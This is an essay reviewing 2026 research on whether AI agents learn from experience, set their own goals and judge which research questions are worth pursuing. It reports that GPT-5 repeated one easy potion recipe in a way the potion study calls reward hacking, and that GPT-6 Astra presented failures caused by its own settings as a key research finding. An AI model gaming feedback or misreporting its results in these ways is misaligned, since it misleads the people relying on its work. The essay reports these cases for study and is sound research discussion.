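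On this account, hard problems extend a model's ability, but forgetting can hide the gain in fields where the model is already strong, such as school mathematics. In unfamiliar fields, the model has less to forget. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including Yue and colleagues' results on ordinary mathematics and Sun and colleagues' results on an invented language. Premise 3 of the argument, that these systems don't learn from exploration, is therefore too strong if it covers training. Models can learn lasting skills by trial and error if some attempts succeed or someone rewards partial progress.

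### What agents carry from one task to the next

After release, an agent normally relies on context and files to remember what it has learned. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a reorganisation renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

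Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. The difference measures learning, because a model that is simply good at databases does well both times. They express it as

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. The best system across six kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, gained 25.4 percent. The same model with a notepad that it kept itself gained 18.2 percent. A system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained only 8.6 percent and cost the most, at $62.80 per full run.

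The agents did better when they kept everything than when they chose what to keep. They also tended to stick to mistaken early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them, which resembles Opus 4.7's behaviour in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The models were from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do considerably better. In a test by Epoch AI, agents play the opening of the same game campaign ten times, and once the harness has compressed the context, they can keep specific information only in notes. Only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a longer context before compression, so some newer models may be better at using a long record.

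Deployed agents retain some of what they find out, but they have been inefficient at it. They could in principle keep a discovery in files for years, but they are weak at choosing what to write down, finding it again and noticing when it has become false.

### Why weights usually stay fixed in use

A model that updated its weights after each experience wouldn't need to reread everything. But many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into models one after another and tested whether earlier ones survived. Training on varied examples of a fact helped models use it in new questions more than repeating the same wording did. Sometimes a model no longer gave a fact as its answer but traces of it remained in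 the model's probabilities, so a fact that a model fails to recall isn't always lost from its weights.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the damage to the weights that calculate how probable each token is. Each token in the vocabulary has its own set. When new training text never uses a token, every step pushes that token's probability down slightly, and a common training method magnifies these small pushes. Changing one setting for these weights removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in seven of eight test setups, with models of up to 12 billion weights. The eighth was unstable. This is progress, but about a third or more of the forgetting remained. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have not yet built the continually learning system with a trillion weights that they are aiming for.

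Feedback is another difficulty. An agent that writes a letter may never learn whether it achieved its purpose. Even where an automatic check exists, success can be too rare to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to predict the result of four successive changes to a string. Reinforcement learning alone left them below 3 percent accuracy. When the models first trained on examples of combined changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to about 50 percent on one version of the task and 61 percent on another, with half as much training text. An agent at work usually has nobody to prepare such examples for each new situation.

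*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompts, several kinds of weight training and compressed context on tasks that changed over time. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards, where feedback is sometimes wrong. No method suited every kind of change. Some changes needed new weights, while outside memory was enough for others. A note about the workshop's lever would probably be enough, but an agent that had to become quicker at understanding unfamiliar machines in general might need new weights.

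A model that keeps changing is hard to check for safety. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time. Benchmark reports, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update itself without changing the released file, though one step in its argument remains open. An unchanged file would help operators establish which model they started from, but if the model has learned something, its behaviour has changed, and the earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

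## Choosing one's own goals

In most of the experiments described so far, including the ARC-AGI-3 games, people decided what the agents should achieve. Premise 3 of the argument is that AI systems lack open-ended goals, meaning goals they set for themselves and keep renewing. To test this, researchers have to let the agent choose its own goals.

### Four kinds of goal

Setting one's own goals can mean several things. Suppose the workshop model's owner tells it to sort the screws, and it first clears a space on the bench. Clearing the bench is a subgoal, which the model adopts only to get the sorting done. If the owner lets it either sort screws or label drawers, it chooses among offered tasks. If the owner gives it no task and it starts building a tower out of screws, it has invented a goal. If it returns to the tower every day to try to make it taller, it has a lasting aim.

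A system can set its own subgoals, invent new goals, or stay with a goal over time, and it can do some of these without the others. The models that proved theorems set themselves many subgoals, but people gave them the theorems. An agent could also invent a new goal every few minutes and never stay with one. An agent with open-ended goals has to invent them and keep some of them long enough to make progress.

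A goal is invented if nobody asked for it or offered it as an option, even though every goal draws on earlier experience or information. A model that builds a tower has read about towers, just as a child who builds one has probably seen one.

### Agents built to set their own goals

Researchers were building agents that generate and pursue their own goals long before language models became capable. Such agents are called "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys the field, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a co-author, helped to found.

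The survey defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the target, such as the position where a block should end up, and R is a function that measures how close the agent has come to it. The agent can calculate R itself, so nobody has to tell it whether it has succeeded. The game-playing agents with curiosity rewards had no goals of this kind, because they never represented a scene in advance and tried to bring it about.

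A robot arm that can push a block along a one-metre table picks a goal, say 80 centimetres, and pushes. The block stops 30 centimetres short, at 50. The robot learns from this miss, then relabels the attempt as a success at moving the block to 50 centimetres and learns from that too. Finally, it updates how it chooses goals. One rule favours the goals on which the robot is improving fastest. Under this rule, it will practise long pushes if its success rate has risen from 30 to 55 percent on those and from 95 to 96 percent on short pushes, and has stayed at zero for lifting the block.

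In the survey, an agent is autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals and the functions that score them. More advanced agents also learn what the possible goals are. Whether a system sets its own goals can depend on where we draw its boundary. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a program that plays Atari games. At the start of each episode, a mechanism picks how much weight the program will give to curiosity and how much to the game's score. Agent57's makers described that mechanism as separate from the agent, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of it. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) excludes agents that only follow language instructions, because they do not set their own goals.

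Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a method that comes closer to invention. The program searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem solver, and accepts the first pair for which it can show that

1. the old solver fails at the new task,
2. the changed solver succeeds at it, and
3. the changed solver still succeeds at every earlier task.

The program then starts again. The search favours tasks that are quick to find and check, so the program tends to invent the easiest task that is still beyond it. A task it has mastered no longer meets condition 1, which is Schmidhuber's version of boredom. Condition 3 prevents catastrophic forgetting. The new task can also be to do an old one in less time or with less memory.

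Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried this with a small neural network that moved a viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task was to look around and stop in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary computer, the network invented and learned 67 new sequences of movements. In a sense it had open-ended goals, because it kept setting itself new ones, but it was as narrow as a chess engine and few people would care about anything it achieved. It is therefore fairly easy to produce endless new goals, but hard to produce ones worth having. Colas and colleagues accept that people will have to judge a goal's worth partly by whether they find the results interesting.

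In all these systems, an engineer wrote the rule that makes the agent set goals. Most language-model agents have no such rule, so the only way to find out whether they set goals is to watch them when they have a choice.

### Choosing which potion to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a fixed recipe that the player didn't know. Some recipes used two of four ingredients (12 possible orderings) and others used all four (24). On each turn the player picked a potion, chose the ingredients and saw whether the flask filled. Some potions shared hidden structure, so one recipe gave a clue to another.

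After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player had 144 turns with a free choice. The player then took an unannounced test, which required brewing every potion four times without feedback. The test also included two new potions, whose recipes the player could work out from the others. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. The test matters because a player who repeats one recipe for all 144 turns can succeed every time while learning only one recipe in six.

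The models played in text, with all earlier turns in their context, and each played the game 50 times. Other researchers had trained one of them, Centaur, on psychology experiments to predict human choices. The table shows averages. Entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly a player spread its choices, from 0 for always choosing one potion to 1.79 for choosing all six equally often.

| | Successful turns, free choice | Surprise test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the last potion | Entropy |
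|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

People typically worked on one potion after another and then practised the recipes in rotation. In a typical run, GPT-5 found one easy recipe, brewed it for the rest of the game and got one-sixth of the test right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept choosing the first potion on the list and failing to make it. Centaur switched potions often but still learned little.

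Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it learned nearly every recipe without being asked to. But its choices were slightly less even than people's, and its test scores hardly varied from run to run, whereas people's scores varied widely. It also did no better than people on the two new potions (9 percent versus 15). Still, its results show that a language model of 2025 could choose a varied set of goals from a list and learn from them.

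Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, so its result may underestimate how it would do with more reasoning. They also asked three of the models to reason step by step, in at most 100 words, before each choice. This raised GPT-5's test score from 22 to 32 percent, but the model repeated potions even more often, in 98 percent of turns. Qwen3's repetition fell from 94 to 69 percent, and its test score doubled to 38 percent. Gemini answered every test question on the original potions correctly and switched potions more often than people did.

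A newer model, GPT-5.4, used a web page to play the version made for people, with medium reasoning effort. It tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, and scored 18 percent on the test. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that trouble operating the page could have contributed. Renaming the potions, telling the models to act like students and shortening their memory made little difference to which goals they chose.

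Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's pattern reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. A more charitable interpretation is that GPT-5 did what the instructions described. The instructions presented a game "where you create potions", with feedback on whether each attempt had worked, and never mentioned learning all the recipes. But people had no incentive to learn the recipes either, and most learned more than half. The study therefore shows a difference in propensity between people and most of these models, but only in choosing among offered tasks, because players could do nothing except brew one of the six potions.

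### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave an AI agent far more freedom. The researchers put Claude Code, a programming assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated body on an island and gave it no task. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text description of every object and its position, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

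Thirteen agents, all named Eko, each spent 30 hours alone on its own copy of the same island. Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events and a file for knowledge and techniques.

The agents built towers and pyramids, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground and tested the island's physics. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, which was too high to jump onto, by stacking cubes or using the rock as a step. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it arranged cubes in a heart as a memorial. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on each of the island's eleven platforms within an hour and succeeded.

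Some of these goals lasted. Agent 12 drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Each time, it first checked its notes for shapes it hadn't made yet. In hour 6, Agent 1 tried to throw a cube up and catch it, but missed every time. It succeeded in hour 9, and by hour 28 it had a cube, the rock and the ring in the air at once.

Agent 10 had noted juggling two cubes as an unsolved challenge. In hour 22 its program reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent realised this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and down. Its program had been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent corrected its notes, withdrew the record and tried again with a proper pause, completing ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. Nobody else was checking, so the agent was holding itself to a standard it had set.

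### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents four goals, with an hour on a new island for each, and gave the same goals to 13 copies with empty notes. The weights were identical, so any difference between the two groups could come only from the notes.

| Goal | Experienced agents | Inexperienced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, at most 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, at most 6 |
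| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but the two lowest towers had only four cubes | About the same, and all taller than four cubes |

The twelve cubes supplied were enough for only two towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough makes new cubes appear, which almost all the experienced agents had found out.

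To check that the notes were responsible, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one belief from an agent's files and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, but did as well as before on the other goals. This is good evidence that the agent had learned something usable from experience, but each test covered only one agent's notes.

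Some of the agents' notes hurt their performance. Agent 7 had recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this note, it built taller towers. Agent 12 tried jumping early on, decided that jumping gave almost no height, marked this as verified and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform, though the other agents regularly jumped onto them. All the agents had instructions in the knowledge file to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and to rewrite any belief that proved false. These instructions didn't help agent 12, because it stopped making the attempts that would have proved it wrong.

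Six agents discovered a technique that the island's designers hadn't known about. In hour 6, agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping. The agent expected the cube to reach about 26 units, but it reached 32. A throw from the ground reached 19.6. The agent suggested that the cube had inherited some of the agent's upward speed, and tested this by throwing the cube while falling. This throw should still have gone higher than the one from the ground if the extra height came only from releasing the cube higher up, but lower if the cube inherited the agent's speed. The cube reached 16.3 units, lower than from the ground.

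The explanation was right. In the island's code, the cube's starting velocity is

throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × velocity of the body.

GPT-5.5, which wrote the code for the designers, had added the last term without being asked. After the technique was deleted from its notes, agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire, up from one minute.

The agent picked an experiment that separated two explanations, which comes close to what Amayuelas and colleagues mean by acting to learn. It also chose for itself what to investigate. It reasoned less carefully elsewhere, calling a delay of a tenth of a second between jumping and throwing optimal without having tried a shorter one.

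These results don't show that free play teaches more than assigned work would. No other group practiced set tasks for 30 hours, and one inexperienced agent learned about the rock during its hour of building towers. It built two, declared that this was the maximum, and then went to look at the rock.

### How much the agents decided for themselves

The researchers gave the agents no task, but they gave each one a personality file, SOUL.md, which included the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described the agent as loving exploration. The main experiment therefore can't show that Opus 4.7 explores without encouragement.

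Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with a very short prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the description wasn't what made the agents so active. But five agents are a small sample, and these agents still had files with instructions to record techniques and hypotheses, which could have given them ideas for what to do. The researchers also counted kinds of activity from a fixed list, so they could have missed differences in how inventive the agents were.

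The description was not enough to produce such variety either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the same file and did much less. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files, and only one reported building a tower. Much of the variety must therefore come from the model, presumably from its training.

The harness also kept the agents going. They often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time an automatic message asked them not to stop and to keep doing whatever they wanted. Sometimes they replied with a single full stop and did nothing. When Cloos and colleagues tried running agents without the hourly reset, they became less active after a few hours and often began idling. The message didn't suggest any activities, so the agents chose their own, but they depended on the harness to make them choose again. This is a weakness if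 having open-ended goals means renewing them without being prompted.

The evidence that the agents were playing depends on the judgments of language models. Opus 4.7 labelled the activities, including those of agents running on Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 5 rated how playful they were. It looked for self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe and a relaxed attitude to goals. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the score adds up all the episodes the judge found, so it rises with how much an agent did as well as how playful it was. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran 18 agents without a task and found that models have stable biases when they assess this kind of behaviour in themselves and others. The results on the four assigned goals are more reliable because they come from counting towers and timing throws.

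As a claim about capability, premise 3 is false for Opus 4.7, which can invent goals, pursue some of them for many hours and learn from them. A defender of the argument can reply that the goals came from the researchers' file and loop. Whether that reply works depends partly on what counts as the agent, as it did for Agent57. Cloos and colleagues count the files and the loop as parts of the agent, which makes the description of Eko as curious part of Eko. If the agent is only the model, the relevant runs are those without SOUL.md, though they still used the loop.

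### Why one study finds repetition and the other variety

| | Potion study | Island study |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could choose | One of six potions, 144 times | Anything its body could do, for 30 hours |
| Sign of success | The flask filled | None, unless the agent defined one |
| Encouragement | The rules of the game | A description of the agent as curious, and messages to continue |
| Main models | Five, most of them from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026 |
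| Measure of variety | How evenly choices were spread | How many kinds of activity occurred |

The use of a newer model explains only part of the contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies. With the potions, it usually stayed with the first one on the list. On the island, 13 agents running on it for ten hours each showed all four signs of play, though less strongly than Opus 4.7. The same model can therefore produce either pattern, depending on the situation.

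GPT-5 also chose its own goals in an experiment by Szeider, who told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents had a memory and a person to write to, but no world to act in. In all three of its runs, GPT-5 started projects, such as designing something in repeated drafts or building a system for organising knowledge, and continued them over several rounds. An agent running on o3, an older OpenAI model, invented a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it and found four mistakes in the program without being able to run it. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 4.1 instead reflected philosophically on its own nature.

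The most important difference may be that a filled flask looks like success, while the island has no comparable sign. Developers train models to find out what counts as success and to achieve it reliably. Once a model has a recipe that works, it can be sure of succeeding again by repeating it. On the island, an agent has to decide what would count as an achievement before it can achieve anything. This explanation fits GPT-5 and Qwen3 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stuck with a potion it could not make.

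The measures also exaggerate the contrast. Agent 12 spent most of its 30 hours arranging cubes on the ground. If the researchers had scored it as Molinaro and colleagues scored the potion players, with "ground pattern" as one option among six, it would have looked nearly as repetitive as GPT-5. It looks inventive because its patterns, such as an anchor and a butterfly, differ from each other, while all flasks of green potion are the same.

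An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the potion players the file that describes them as curious, or by adding a score to the island, but neither study tried this.

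## Posing questions worth answering

The island agents chose their own goals, but nobody else had a reason to care whether agent 12 drew an anchor or a butterfly. Researchers need goals that matter to other people as well. The models that proved famous theorems didn't have to find such goals, because people had already picked the theorems.

### The objection that people supplied the problems

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI released its 300 results, Frank accepted that they were a real achievement but thought they implied little for the rest of science. He argues that in most sciences, someone has to see that a thing exists before trying to explain it. Nobody can derive mountains, living things or societies from axioms, so a scientist has to live among them to know what they are and why they are worth studying. He thinks current AI is bad at this. The household-robot experiment gives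 this view some support, since its agents almost never mentioned a puddle spreading towards a power strip.

People chose the best-known problems, but this doesn't show that a model would have chosen badly. A company that wants to demonstrate its model's ability has good reason to pick famous problems, whatever the model might have picked.

Frank also quotes an open letter from mathematicians, who call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, develops this idea from his own career. He says one of his best results, Theorem 0.5, was "shockingly easy to prove" and also easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal. One of its definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture,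 which made his reputation, and other mathematicians used the paper's language in a 700-page book. He calls the David Bessis who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David Bessis who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

If Bessis is right, a count of theorems leaves out much of what mathematicians do. The Riemann proof illustrates this, because it settled the question in 17 million lines that nobody can read. His argument shows that proving a conjecture someone else has stated is weak evidence that a model can invent good definitions, but it doesn't show that models can't.

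Roitblat (2025) makes the broader claim in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that models "depend heavily on human input to provide well-structured problems", architecture and training data. A well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions, a set of possible states and a set of allowed moves. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute when a model solves a problem, including the number of layers in its network, the prompt and the choice of problem. He lists one contribution from the machine, adjusting weights during training.

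Much of the first list is about how people build the learner. Children don't choose the structure of their brains either, and we don't conclude that they can't think for themselves. Problem selection is a fairer complaint, because people do learn to choose problems.

Roitblat also argues that models can't solve new "insight problems", where the solver has to see the problem differently and gets no sign of progress until then. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A full board has more than 12 million domino arrangements, so a person can't realistically try them one by one. But each domino covers one black and one red square, and the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

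He accepted that models could repeat insights they had read about, but said they could not solve such a problem when nobody knew the answer. The unit distance result refutes this, because the problem had been open for 80 years and the natural first steps towards the answer gave no sign of progress. His point about who selects the problems still stands.

### Output that stays novel and learnable

A program that posed its own problems could easily pose worthless ones forever. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that rules out many such programs. It defines a system as open-ended to a particular observer if what the system produces stays both novel and learnable. The definition is about a system's output, so meeting it is different from having open-ended goals.

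Suppose the observer has seen the first t items and tries to predict item T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error and E for its average over chance. The output is novel if, for every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

So something harder to predict is always on its way. The output is learnable if seeing more items always helps, which means that whenever t < t′ < T,

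E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A program can print true statements about multiplication, with its nth line giving the product of two random n-digit numbers. The fourth line might be 3,417 × 8,206 = 28,039,902. A reader who can multiply and knows the pattern learns only which numbers were chosen, which takes about 26 bits to specify on line four. The table compares this program with a productive research programme, using invented figures for the research programme.

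| Items already read | Programme: surprise at items 4, 5, 6 | Random theorems: surprise at items 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 14, 19 | 26, 33, 40 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 15 | 26, 33, 40 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 12 | 26, 33, 40 |

In both cases later items are more surprising, so both are novel. Only the research programme is learnable, because each paper makes the next ones easier to anticipate, while reading a thousand products doesn't help predict the next pair of numbers. If the multiplication program used four-digit numbers throughout, the surprise would stay at 26 bits and its output wouldn't be novel either, like the noisy TV's.

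Hughes and colleagues use a similar example, in which a research student reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each helps with what follows.

The definition doesn't require the results to be important. What counts as interesting depends on which errors the observer cares about. For example, a student may ignore a paper's font but study its method closely. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing "obscure theorems". A series of ever deeper results about a subject nobody needs could still meet both conditions for a patient enough reader.

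The definition also doesn't require a system to choose its own problems. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, even though people invented Go and set winning as its goal. Their reason is that during training it kept finding ways to play that experts couldn't predict but could learn from. They also describe AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, as open-ended for about a month, after which its new abilities began to level off.

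They judged that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended. They argued that an observer who had fully modelled a fixed set of training data would eventually find nothing new in the output, but conceded that this argument could fail if a model was retrained on new data or combined ideas within its context. Developers have since trained models extensively by trial and error, and the results of 2026 surprised expert observers. It is harder to establish whether those results also make later ones easier to anticipate, especially where the proofs are unreadable.

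### What automated research systems choose

Programs that propose mathematical ideas are older than language models. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) describes systems such as AM, from 1976, which relied on often hundreds of handwritten rules for judging what was interesting. Newer systems need fewer such rules, but people still decide a great deal in advance.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by repeatedly altering them and keeping the versions that score well. It improved a bound in the kissing problem, which is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size at once (six on a flat table, 12 in ordinary space). Mishra and colleagues observe that such discoveries have depended on targets people set or on carefully designed rules.

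*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system with more freedom, which proposes research ideas, designs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its machine-learning experiments covered diffusion models (which generate images and other data), language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to handle new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. One paper the system generated is about balancing coarse and fine features in small diffusion models. The system chose that question within a subject its makers had supplied.

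AutoDiscovery chooses its own hypotheses, guided by the reward for changed beliefs described earlier. If the language model's confidence in a hypothesis goes from 20 to 90 percent, the reward is the same whether the hypothesis concerns the cause of a disease or the length of file names. A large change in belief shows that the result was unexpected, but not that it was important.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

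| System | What people fix | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and the scoring | Changes to the program |
| The AI Scientist | The area of research | The idea and the experiments |
| AutoDiscovery | The data and the reward for changed beliefs | The hypotheses |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | The ten failures and the tests for them | Training methods and data |

In these arrangements, the systems decided only what people let them decide, and they may be able to decide more than that well. The objection that people supplied the problems is therefore correct here, but it doesn't establish how a model would use more freedom.

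*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for original academic research and got something "actually interesting and useful". This is weak evidence, because it is one person's verdict on work he had requested. The evidence would be much stronger if specialists spent months of their own time on a question that a model had chosen for itself.

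### Tests of research judgement

The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

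An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models at the time scored 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

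That mistake matters for posing questions because a researcher who can't tell a discovery from an equipment fault will follow up the wrong things. But Epoch assigned the projects, so its tests mostly measure judgement within a given task.

AI agents also still struggle to find a new idea for a given purpose. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The comparison is with a single successful paper, however, and most human attempts presumably fall short of published successes too.

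In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise a good proposal. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals, then had experienced researchers score each one from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all with scores at least two points apart and judgements the researchers felt confident about. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

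Claude Fable 5 picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the human estimate. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

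Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of agents. Being good at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

However, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised this to 68 percent, and keeping only large differences in score raised it to 77 percent. The test therefore measures agreement with experts on the clearer cases, and a model would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

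Mishra and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics each thought about ten school competition problems for at least a minute before rating them from 0 to 100. Twelve models rated the same problems 20 times each.

The models' mean ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's mean ratings from problem to problem. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's means accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's. So the best models predicted people's mean ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

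Individual ratings matched less well. If half the people rate a problem 20 and half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but matches no one's rating. The mismatch can be measured by how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one set into the other, which is 30 points in this example. In the study, the distance was 9.5 points between two groups of people and 21.2 between people and GPT-5. Pooling four models reduced it to 9.1. Varied tastes are useful in research because people who all find the same problem interesting will leave others untouched.

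The models' ratings of how interesting problems were also closely tracked their ratings of how difficult they were. In reasoning models, one rating accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the other, compared with an average of 47 percent for people. A reasoning model that ranked research problems this way would favour hard ones, even though hard problems can be as pointless as easy ones.

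Three of the models then wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand. People who didn't know where the problems came from gave them average ratings of 59 to 63 out of 100. No one rated human-written problems alongside them, so it is unclear how good those scores are. Models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like, and the best accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation.

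The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and school competition problems are very different from research. Still, the three kinds of test suggest that models have learned roughly what people find interesting but are much less reliable at judging which research is worth doing.

### People also work on other people's problems

Human researchers rarely invent their problems from nothing. Guth and Katz made their names partly by solving a problem Erdős posed, and the conjecture that made Bessis's reputation was already classical in his field. Supervisors commonly give doctoral students their first problems. By Frank's description, all these people received both the problem and the history of work on it, so working on a supplied problem can't by itself make a researcher narrow.

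The reply has a limit, because somebody had to pose those problems, and a field whose members could only solve problems would eventually run out of them. Many researchers also move from given problems to their own, as Bessis did when he generalised an existing theory because he sensed it could yield more.

Ideas about what makes a question good have also changed. *Math after AI* (2026) points out that scientific communities have valued different things over time, and that mathematicians today prize proving theorems. Bessis complains that they now give no credit for definitions. If machines make theorems easier to prove, mathematicians may come to value questions and concepts more, which would give people a stronger reason to train models to produce them.

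The mathematician Matt Baker expects models to manage this. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he predicts that AI will soon be as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive, and probably much more so. He sees nothing "inherently non-mechanical" in human ingenuity, which is a reason to think machines could acquire taste but not evidence that they have it.

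### Training a model's taste

Reinforcement learning needs a score. A proof checker can score proofs, but nothing comparable exists for judging whether a question is worth answering. If someone found a good way to score questions, models might learn to choose problems much as they learned to solve them. Researchers have tried several methods.

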